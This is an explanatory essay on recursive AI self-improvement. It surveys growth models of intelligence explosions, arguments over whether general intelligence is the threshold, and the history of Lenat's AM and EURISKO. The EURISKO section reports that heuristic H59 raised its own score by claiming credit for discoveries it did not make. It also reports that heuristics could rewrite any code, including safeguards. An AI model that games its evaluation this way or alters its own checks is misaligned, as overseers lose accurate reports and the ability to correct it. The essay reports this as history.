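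In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) replied that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Even if a small advantage had a huge effect then, it might have very little effect fifty generations later. Thorstad also objected that the example is about skill at design, not intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent machines. Both objections seem right, and Chalmers thought diminishing returns might be the most serious obstacle of this kind.

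### Why research gets harder

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are near the surface and easy to fool, but the ones that remain are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer. In drug research, for example, every billion dollars of inflation-adjusted spending in the 1950s led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one.

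Computer chips are a more relevant example. From 1971 to 2014, researchers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. But their productivity fell eighteen-fold, so later doublings took far more people and money than early ones. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because easy ideas run out no matter who is looking for them.

He adds that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. (The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look, since Elo ratings are already logarithms.)

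There is strong evidence that research gets harder, but this does not mean progress must slow down. Moore's law went through about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so an eighteen-fold fall in productivity means each doubling took only about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If every doubling of chip capacity had also doubled research effort, effort would have grown much faster than difficulty. But the chips could not do the research, so the extra effort had to come from people and money. With AI, some of it might come from the improvements themselves.

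### The growth equation

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, sets out the standard way to compare growing difficulty with growing effort. It starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $A$ is the level of technology. For AI, it is the efficiency of the software, or how much work the same computers can do.
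- $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is how productive each one is.
- $\lambda$, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate work and get in each other's way.
- $\beta$, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time $A$ doubles, the percentage growth rate that the same researchers can achieve falls by a factor of $2^{\beta}$.

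With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows for any $\beta$ above 0, as Thorstad expects. But suppose that AI can do research as well as people can. A fixed amount of computing power, $C$, can then run a number of AI researchers proportional to $A$, because more efficient software leaves room for more copies. Replacing $L$ with $CA$ gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

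What matters now is whether $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. This table shows what happens when $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the first doubling of $A$ takes a year:

| $\beta$ | Exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 8 years |
| 0.8 | 1 | The same | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.81 times as long | About six and a half weeks |

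Growth slows in the first row, is exponential in the second, and is faster than any exponential in the third. If the third row continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would occur within about 5.3 years.

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, so Thorstad's evidence alone cannot rule out the third. He would have to show that $\beta$ exceeds $\lambda$ for AI research, or that the equation leaves out something important. He does note that some models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity.

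Ord points out that the AI researchers in the equation become more numerous but never more intelligent, so he calls the result a labour explosion. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since the same researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

Counting copies as researchers is also questionable. In the comments on *rebooting the singularity*, a post about a reply to sceptics by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, one reader objected that each new researcher brings new ideas and training, while each copy of an AI is an identical clone. A co-author answered that copies can retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates. The reader replied that a company of copies of one engineer would share all of that engineer's blind spots. If the reader is right, doubling the number of copies adds less research effort than doubling a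 varied human staff, and the feedback is weaker.

The same reader checked the paper's figures for $\lambda/\beta$, which came from an earlier survey of research productivity. For linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under a set of constraints, the corrected 90 percent confidence interval ran from 0.82 to 2.42. That range includes both values at which growth slows and values at which it explodes.

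### Different meanings of *r*

The letter $r$ stands for several quantities in this literature. In Ord's paper, it is the exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$. In Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's, it is the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. Both equal 1 when $\lambda$ equals $\beta$ and exceed 1 when $\lambda$ is larger, so either can be used to tell whether growth speeds up, but their values usually differ. In the last row of the table above, the exponent is 1.3 and the ratio is 1.6.

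Some other papers use $r$ for quantities unrelated to this condition. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use it for the price of computing power, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses it for the basic pace of research without feedback. Values of $r$ from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### Why a minimum round time rules out a singularity

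When the exponent is above 1, the growth equation has a singularity, a finite date at which $A$ becomes infinite. Ord shows that this result depends on treating feedback as continuous. In practice, an improvement can contribute to the next one only after going round a loop, and each round takes time.

If $dA/dt=A^2$ in continuous time, with $A$ starting at 1 and time in years, $A$ reaches infinity after exactly one year. If each round instead takes a year and adds $A^2$ to $A$, the values at the end of the first five years are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. After ten years $A$ has 209 digits, but it remains finite after any number of years.

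The same is true of any rule that adds a finite amount per round, as long as rounds have a minimum length. Only finitely many rounds can then fit before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. Growth can still outrun every exponential without reaching a singularity. In continuous models, this requires an unusual equation, such as $dA/dt=A\log A$, but when rounds have a minimum length, it is the normal form of very fast growth.

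A singularity requires the rounds to shorten towards zero duration quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord proves that if they do, adding 1 to $A$ in every round would be enough, so the gains don't have to grow.

In an old argument by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over chip design, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The faster AI needs only one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after that. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings take four years in total. But if no doubling can take less than a week, computers are about 256 times as fast after four years, and their speed then doubles every week.

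Ord finds it highly unlikely that round times could get arbitrarily close to zero. He suggests that growth might start at a human pace, speed up as AI shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and finally level off. Growth would stay finite on this path, but it could still be dangerous. Ord notes that research at ten times its normal speed would fit a decade of progress into each year, even if the shape of the growth curve stayed the same.

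### Computing power as a bottleneck

A process can speed up only as much as its slowest parts allow. Thorstad's example is an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work becomes faster and the rest does not. Even if that part took no time, the algorithm would be only ten times as fast.

Experiments may be the slow part of AI research. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power, so a lab with a million AI researchers but no extra computers might have far more ideas than it could test. Whitfill and Wu add this limit to the growth equation. They assume that an AI can fully replace human researchers and that the supply of computing power is fixed. Whether growth explodes then depends on $\sigma$, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace extra computing in research.

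| How easily thinking replaces computing | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Easily ($\sigma>1$) | $\lambda>\beta$ |
| Moderately ($\sigma=1$) | $(1-\gamma)\lambda>\beta$, where $\gamma$ is computing's share of research effort |
| Poorly ($\sigma<1$) | $\beta<0$, so ideas get easier to find |

The last condition is very demanding, because if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so they think a low $\sigma$ would probably prevent an explosion that relied on software alone.

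To estimate $\sigma$, they collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should have shifted heavily towards computing, and they did. The estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58, which suggests no bottleneck.

But the models also grew, so testing an idea at close to full size took more and more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate became −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At 0, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

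Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of the computing used for training in every company and every year. For the second estimate, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, below the critical value, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

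How much computing power limits progress depends largely on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from models a thousandth of full size, the same computers can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI would be no better than people at learning from small experiments. If it were better, it could ease the bottleneck without new chips.

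### A factor that changes as AI improves

The quantities $\lambda$ and $\beta$ stay constant in the growth equation. Mikhail Burtsev, the author of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, lets the strength of the feedback and the difficulty of research both change as AI gets better. His version of the multiplication factor, which he calls the recursive reproduction number, is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

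Here $a$ is how strongly a small gain in AI capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction $\chi$ is how much of this effect remains after testing, approval and deployment to reach the next system, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. This $\sigma$ is unrelated to Whitfill and Wu's $\sigma$.

When a lab gets slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been, it has used up some of the easier ideas, which slows its progress in proportion to $\sigma$. After a delay, its better AI speeds up its progress in proportion to $\chi a$. The lead grows if $\chi a$ is larger than $\sigma$ and fades otherwise.

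The lab's overall speed doesn't appear in the formula, because it multiplies both effects equally. A lab that doubles its budget may therefore progress much faster while its factor stays well below 1, and a slow lab may have a factor above 1. In the simple growth equation, $\lambda$ corresponds to $\chi a$ and $\beta$ to $\sigma$, so Burtsev's factor is $\lambda/\beta$.

For his numerical examples, Burtsev puts capability, $x$, on a scale from 0, for AI today, to 1, for the limit of the present approach to AI. He assumes that

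$$\chi=\frac{1}{1+e^{-kx}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma=\frac{\beta}{1-x}.$$

As $x$ rises, more of each gain gets through to the next system, at a rate that depends on $k$. But research also gets harder, and near the limit it gets harder without bound. (This $\beta$ sets how sharply progress slows near the limit and is not the $\beta$ of the growth equation.) Putting the two formulas together gives

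$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}(x)=\frac{a\,\chi(x)\,(1-x)}{\beta}.$$

One of his scenarios has $a=3$, $\beta=2$ and $k=10$. The factor at three points is

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}(0)&=\tfrac{3}{2}\times0.5\times1=0.75,\\
\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}(0.2)&\approx\tfrac{3}{2}\times0.881\times0.8\approx1.06,\\
\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}(0.5)&\approx\tfrac{3}{2}\times0.993\times0.5\approx0.745.
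\end{aligned}$$

Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at $x=0.5$ and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at $x=0.8$. In this scenario, improvements start to compound at about $x=0.11$ and stop compounding at about $x=0.30$, well before AGI. At AGI, the factor is roughly back to its starting value.

Compounding is slow even at its peak of about 1.06. Burtsev assumes that an improvement takes half a year to affect later research. With that delay, a small lead would take at least about six years to double, however much the lab spent.

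Stronger feedback changes his results a great deal. The next table gives them for five values of $a$, along with the factor at the start and at AGI, calculated from his formula.

| $a$ | Factor at the start | Factor at AGI | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
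| 3 | 0.75 | 0.745 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 3.72 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

In the last two rows, improvements compound at the start, long before AGI. When $a$ is 6, they stop compounding between AGI and ASI. When $a$ is 15, they compound until after ASI, and the time from AGI to ASI shrinks from 72 years to less than six months.

Burtsev calls his parameters illustrative and says that no direct measurements constrain $a$, $\beta$ or $k$, so his results are not forecasts. He set the no-feedback date for AGI at 2050 to fit surveys of experts, and he chose where to put AGI and ASI on the scale. The 72-year interval without feedback depends heavily on that choice, and would have been 32 years if he had put ASI at 0.7 instead of 0.8.

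His scenarios also assume a fixed limit on what the present approach can achieve, so compounding always stops eventually. A scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and restart compounding. In this model, AI could go through several periods of compounding, with slower progress in between.

### Estimating the strength of the feedback

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, independently derived a similar condition and tried to estimate whether AI research meets it. They asked when there would be a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

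They measure feedback with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Better algorithms affect further progress in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the research. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

$$e_{\text{direct}}+e_{\text{capability}}\times e_{\text{research}}>1,$$

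where $e_{\text{direct}}$ covers the difficulty of the next improvement, $e_{\text{capability}}$ is how much better algorithms raise AI capability, and $e_{\text{research}}$ is how much that capability speeds up research. In the growth equation, the direct term is $1-\beta$ and the product is $\lambda$, so this is again the condition that $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

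To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They roughly estimate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in a little over a year, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic engineers became four times as productive over that period, as a company survey suggested, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. The feedback would then be a little under 60 percent as strong as the condition requires.

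The 9 percent figure may be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and because making engineers more productive speeds up only part of the research. It may also be too low, because it is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the first ten points had added nothing and the last six had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those six would have been worth about 26 percent, well above the threshold.

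The data are also poor. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for how much companies spend on running AI to do research, one of the main things they need to know. They cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. Whitfill and Wu had assumed that research used a third as much computing as training. In a note for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors called its calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

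An acceleration might also be short. Suppose that training a model has two stages that cost the same, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress may speed up for a while, but even if that stage became free, training would still cost half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others. They expect the biggest gains where checking whether a change has worked costs little.

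### A balance of rates, with no fixed level

In these models, compounding depends on how quickly better AI adds to research compared with how quickly research gets harder. This condition doesn't specify a level of intelligence, so the models give no general reason to expect compounding to start at the human level or at any other.

The simplest growth equation has no threshold level of $A$. Since $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are constants, growth speeds up at every value of $A$ if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and slows down at every value if it is smaller.

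A threshold can exist only if something in the balance changes as AI improves. In Burtsev's scenario where $a$ is 3, compounding begins because more of each gain carries over to the next system. That could happen because the AI has become cleverer, or because a company has started to test and approve changes more efficiently with the same AI.

Burtsev shows that several labs can each have a factor below 1 while the network they form has a factor above 1. Suppose that in each of two labs, an improvement leads to 0.7 further improvements inside the lab and 0.4 in the other lab. Each lab's progress would die out on its own, but together they have a factor of 1.1, so their improvements compound. A network of labs could therefore cross the threshold by sharing more research, without any of their systems becoming more intelligent.

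Chalmers accepted in 2010 that a system far less intelligent than a person could start the process if it were able to design better systems, though he thought it was not obvious that any such system would exist. His argument works for any ability that helps to produce more of itself, and programming was one of his examples, so it doesn't need a general measure of intelligence. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues' condition includes only the abilities that help to improve algorithms. AI progress could accelerate in those abilities and still be slow in everything else.

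Someone who believes in a threshold of general ability can still reasonably reply that the equations may not apply until AI is fairly general. Replacing human researchers with copies of an AI in the equations assumes that the AI can do a researcher's whole job. Until it can, $L$ is mostly people, and their number does not rise when the software gets better. On this view, general ability matters because it allows better software to increase $L$, and the balance of rates determines what happens afterwards. The equations cannot show whether a machine needs general intelligence to do a researcher's job.

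## Why the threshold is said to be general intelligence

Yudkowsky made the best-known case that only a fairly general intelligence can keep improving itself. He developed it between 1998 and 2002, partly by asking why programs applied to themselves stopped improving after a few gains.

### What a compiler does not understand

In *Re: AI big wins*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that "running an optimizing compiler on an optimizing compiler doesn't go to infinity". He thought speeding up a program was useful only if it freed computing power for more intelligence. Suppose a compiler looks up names by reading through a list from the top. When run on its own code, it can make each step of that search faster. But it can't replace the list with an index, because that would require information about what the list is for, and a compiler has no information about the purpose of code.

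In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky described four levels at which an AI might understand its own code:

1. It can rewrite code without changing the method, as a compiler does.
2. It can recognise that two different methods serve the same purpose, and swap one for the other.
3. It can connect a simple measure of usefulness, such as how quickly it recalls a concept, to the code responsible. It can then invent new methods and test them.
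4. It has a concept of intelligence as the product of all its parts working together, so it can add a new kind of thinking and fit it in with the rest.

He thought in 2002 that no AI could reach even the second level by itself, and that a program that didn't start with substantial intelligence would stay at the first. This is the core of his case for generality. To know why a part of a mind is useful, a program has to know what the other parts do with it, and a program that knows this is no longer very narrow. Even the fourth level doesn't guarantee progress, since the AI's inventions might be worse than what its programmers had already written.

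Hanson had raised the problem of diminishing returns with Yudkowsky in 1998. Yudkowsky agreed that improvements would get harder to find at any one level of intelligence, but replied that the important question was whether the gains at one level would bring new ideas within reach. He compared the AI to someone on a ladder whose arms grow at each rung, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A climber who can't reach the next rung fairly soon will probably be stuck until a human gives a boost.

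The ladder makes a sharp threshold seem natural because it has gaps between its rungs. If possible improvements lie closer together, a slightly better AI will find slightly more of them, and no particular level of intelligence will be a threshold. Yudkowsky also assumed that an AI would advance in spurts because it has a single level of intelligence, whereas a scientific community has many ordinary researchers and a few geniuses. A laboratory that uses many different AIs alongside human researchers looks more like the scientific community.

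Yudkowsky didn't expect self-improvement to make up for a program's lack of intelligence. *Re: Seed AI milestones* distinguishes weak self-improvement, in which an outside process of constant power improves the system, from strong self-improvement, in which the improver itself gets better. Human knowledge has grown exponentially, but human intelligence was already powerful when that growth began. A seed AI would start out weak, so its early growth might be much slower, and he expected programmers to do nearly all the work at that stage.

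In his doctoral research in 1984, for example, Mike Perry wrote a small program that adjusted a copy of itself, tested the copy on problems such as finding a short route through many cities, and used the score to choose further adjustments. The improved copy was then used to make the next round of adjustments. After two or three rounds, the program found no further improvements.

In *Re: Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) suggested three reasons why Perry's program failed. Its methods were not general enough. Extra computing power only gave it the same results sooner, whereas a chess program with more power plays better moves. The program doing the improving was also too similar to the one it was improving, and both were too simple. Because Perry's program had all three faults, its failure can't establish that the lack of generality was the one that mattered.

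### How EURISKO changed its own rules

The most famous early attempt at self-improvement is EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976. It followed his program AM, which explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM represented each mathematical concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp and made new concepts by altering the code. For example, AM could replace "set" with "list" in the code that recognises a set of sets and get a related concept worth exploring.

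In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) explained that AM did well because useful mathematical ideas tend to be short when written in Lisp. As AM built on its discoveries, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its changes to them seldom produced anything useful. AM needed new heuristics for its new concepts but had no way to find them.

Lenat's solution was to apply the heuristics to one another. At first the results were terrible, because many heuristics had conditions or actions more than a page long, and almost any change to code that long broke it. Over six years, he divided each heuristic into many small labelled slots, such as one for a quick test of relevance and one for conjectures. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to work again. EURISKO could also define new kinds of slot, so it could extend, in a limited way, the language its rules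 were written in.

One sequence of changes went like this:

1. A heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, so another heuristic suggested generalising it.
2. EURISKO replaced an "and" in H12's relevance test with an "or". The new version claimed to be relevant much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before.
3. EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.
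4. It gave each of these rules some chance of taking effect and recorded how they performed. Two survived, one of them in altered form.

So EURISKO did change the rules by which it changed its rules. A compiler never does this.

### What EURISKO won

EURISKO's best-known success was in a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and derived new design rules from the differences between winners and losers. Most players brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's 1981 fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In the first exchange of fire in a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships and the enemy about 5, which left 81 against 15. Five exchanges were enough to destroy the enemy. EURISKO won the tournament,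 and after the organisers changed the rules, it won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships.

Lenat acknowledged that these discoveries were mainly loopholes. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

Lenat also had a large part in EURISKO's win. The program ran for 1,300 hours, and about every 12 hours of running time he removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. EURISKO was therefore far from improving itself unaided, and Lenat largely supplied the judgement about which changes to keep.

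H59, one of the earliest heuristics EURISKO invented, shows why the program needed that help. EURISKO scored the worth of each heuristic from 0 to 1,000, and H59 quickly rose to nearly the maximum. Lenat found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could change any of the program's code, including any safeguard, so he eventually put a small part of the code beyond their reach. Another new heuristic stated that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. That heuristic happened to be among the first EURISKO deleted, which ended the problem.

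EURISKO's results in other areas were mixed. It found a compact three-dimensional circuit element and a flaw in the Lisp system it ran on. In mathematics, about 500 hours of work produced 200 interesting concepts, 11 of them valuable new heuristics, but no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat had hoped that the program would rewrite the code that controlled it, but its attempts always led to bugs. He blamed its poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. That fits Yudkowsky's account fairly well, since EURISKO could alter small pieces of its rules but didn't understand the system they belonged to.

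### Too little knowledge, or the wrong design

EURISKO produced no takeoff, and Ken Haase observed in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians" had followed AM either. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown traced AM's limits to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat later decided there was a more basic cause, and in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) he and Feigenbaum argued that both programs probably had enough methods but far too little knowledge. They compared the programs to a campfire that dies because it is small and too far from the nearest trees.

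On this view, learning depends on what one already knows, so a program that starts with very little will learn very little. Knowledge of a single field isn't enough. Each new fact helps more than the last until the program becomes competent, but later facts mostly help with rare cases. To handle the unexpected, a program often has to use general knowledge or an analogy from a distant field. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that building this broad knowledge base would take just under a million entries, about 200 person-years of work and $50 million. People would enter the first part by hand. The program would then learn faster by reading, and finally by making discoveries of its own.

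This is a critical-mass argument whose threshold is general knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum held that AI already had adequate reasoning methods and needed more knowledge. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought EURISKO's heuristics might get faster at finding the same sorts of improvements but couldn't find new sorts, so it needed a richer design, with many specialised parts that could together represent almost any process. A EURISKO with vastly more knowledge would have kept improving if Lenat was right, but would have stalled again, somewhat later, if Yudkowsky was.

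Cyc, Lenat's project to build the knowledge base, ran for roughly forty years without reaching the stage of rapid independent learning. That counts against his forecast, though perhaps only against entering knowledge by hand. A more direct test would have varied EURISKO's knowledge and its methods separately, to see which change delayed its stall. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Outsiders couldn't easily run such studies on EURISKO. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a forum discussion, complained that Lenat had never released the source code and that an introductory paper left programmers mystified about how it worked.

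Poor testing is another possible explanation, and if it was the main problem, EURISKO needed better tests more than it needed breadth. EURISKO did best where it had a way to score its ideas, as in the war game. In mathematics it relied more on its own estimates of what was interesting, and H59 shows how easily its scoring could go wrong. Lenat listed the ability to run experiments among the requirements for automated discovery, and he warned that a simulator limits what a program can find. A program that experiments on a simulation of Newton's physics might discover Newton's laws, but not Einstein's.

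EURISKO is awkward evidence for a generality threshold in another way. Lenat applied it to eight areas, which made it unusually broad for its time, but its great victories came from exploiting details in the rules of one game. Lenat thought its lack of common sense helped there, because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet should look like.

### The argument from apes to humans

A separate argument compares humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two species' genes are very similar. Yet humans live all over the planet and build rockets, while chimpanzees use a few simple tools. Hall calculated that about as many humans are born every eight hours as there are chimpanzees in the world. If modest changes to a brain had such a large effect, modest changes to an AI might too.

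Hall thought the difference was too great to be a matter of degree, and suggested that humans had acquired a general, unlimited ability to learn. His other example was the Neanderthals. Their brains were about 10 percent larger than modern humans', but their technology, as he described it, hardly changed for 100,000 years. This suggests that the important change was in how brains work, not in their size. But Hall warned that information about Neanderthals goes out of date quickly, and his claim that they lacked a general learning ability was only an inference from the slow pace of their inventions.

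Yudkowsky added in 2002 that human intelligence is unlikely to be near a natural limit. Humans were the first species to pass the minimum needed for rapid cultural growth, and it would be a strange coincidence if the upper limit for minds were at the same level. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that the returns to intelligence can't have been falling steeply, because natural selection kept favouring cleverer ancestors of humans despite the disadvantages of large brains.

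Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that chimpanzees are bad at technology mainly because natural selection had not favoured that ability. Once selection among human ancestors did start to favour making tools and learning from others, progress was rapid because the easy gains were still there. AI developers, he argued, look for useful abilities from the beginning, so they should find crude versions of each ability first and then better ones, without a long period in which one small change would bring a great advantage.

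A defender of the ape argument can answer that developers select only for what they measure. If an ability depends on several parts working together, the parts may add little to any test score until all of them are in place. Evolution always selected for survival and reproduction, which technology eventually helped enormously, yet it took hundreds of millions of years to produce an animal that could develop technology. Christiano could respond that the early steps probably didn't improve survival or reproduction, because a brain built for learning from others is of little use when the others know almost nothing.

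His reply is persuasive for abilities that developers actively pursue, such as programming, but weaker for abilities that they can't easily test, such as judging which research projects deserve a year's work.

### Many pieces and shared culture

Hanson doubted that the human advantage came from a better design for individual minds. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he emphasised that humans could share what they learned, so innovations accumulated across whole populations. He expected AI to progress similarly, through many small pieces that different groups develop and exchange. He also sided with Lenat about EURISKO, and thought that programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little.

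The timing supports him. People with brains much like ours lived as foragers for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, so most of the gap between a forager and a rocket engineer arose without a comparable change in brains.

Small differences in sharing can also produce a threshold. Suppose that in each generation a group of foragers discovers 5 new skills, plus one more for every 20 it already has, and forgets a tenth of its old skills. Its stock of skills levels off at 100. If the group is no better at inventing but forgets only one skill in a hundred, its stock never levels off and eventually grows by about 4 percent per generation. In the first case, each skill leads to an average of half a new skill before the group forgets it, a multiplication factor of 0.5. In the second, the factor is 5.

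An obvious reply to Hanson is that culture needs a suitable brain. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn engineering, so something about human brains must have made it possible to accumulate culture. Hanson can accept this and still deny that AI will go through a similar transition. Programs can already copy one another exactly, and developers learn from each other's published work, so AI may not have a similar barrier left to cross. But a copied file is useful only to a program that can build on it, and EURISKO could have stored a library of books without understanding them.

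### The bootstrap fallacy

Critics who speak of the bootstrap fallacy most often mention the programs AM and EURISKO. Hall noticed that, in such failures, programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside an area chosen in advance, while more general programs "learned" only when people programmed them. Genetic programming, which breeds and selects pieces of code, had the same limitation.

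He also considered a theoretical reason for the pattern. Any learner has to favour some explanations over others, which is called inductive bias. A strong bias lets it learn quickly but makes it miss whatever the bias excludes. Every practical learner should therefore be limited in scope, which would rule out both general learners and unlimited self-improvement. Hall again replied by pointing to the scientific community, whose members have different biases. This is a good argument for variety, but it applies equally to a community of specialists.

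Evolution is harder to explain for anyone who thinks generality is essential. Like AM, it searches among small changes and builds on what it finds. Hall remarked that it should have stalled at single-celled life, yet it produced animals and eventually people. He inferred that some technique must keep the search manageable as complexity grows, and that programmers might be able to copy it. Evolution has no general intelligence and no understanding of its products. Yudkowsky admitted in 2002 that general cognition might not be required in theory, because "evolution managed without it", but he still thought that aiming for general cognition was the best strategy. Evolution also used so many organisms and so much time that its record is weak evidence that a narrow program could improve quickly.

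### Breadth, self-understanding or skill at AI research

"General intelligence" can mean at least three things in this argument. The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, the collection that published Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, combines two of them when it loosely defines a general AI as one that solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and has a reasonable degree of self-understanding.

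Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted AI systems to have broad knowledge because nobody can predict which distant fact will turn out to be useful. This seems as true of AI research as of anything else. But the benefit is a matter of degree. A researcher who knows twice as many fields may see more analogies without reaching a point where discoveries suddenly begin to multiply.

Yudkowsky's four levels describe something closer to self-understanding than to general intelligence. The compiler fails because it doesn't understand what its parts are for, and knowing more about medicine or law wouldn't help. But a program can understand its successor's design without understanding how its own mind works, so the requirement is to understand AI systems.

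The remaining candidate for the threshold is skill at AI research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) starts the feedback at the point where AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems. Some of Yudkowsky's own writings are compatible with this. In 2002 he suggested that an AI with a special sense for code, like the one humans have for visual scenes, might program better than people before it matched them in general. In an earlier post, *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, he guessed that the key ability was "architecture", though he said he wasn't certain. Yampolskiy mentions a far more demanding view, that a system would need more than human ability to begin improving itself. That would be a catch-22, because self-improvement is supposed to be how it gets that ability.

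Whether a system can be good at research without broad knowledge probably depends on the research. According to Hall, the computer scientist Lou Steinberg thought automatic programming had failed because understanding what a customer wants from a program can require knowledge about anything in the world. Hall therefore expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. But some goals in AI research need little explanation. A system could work on making a model predict text more accurately with the same computing power while knowing nothing about customers, because progress can be measured directly. If the goal is a model with better scientific judgement, somebody has to decide what counts as good judgement, and a narrow system may not be able to.

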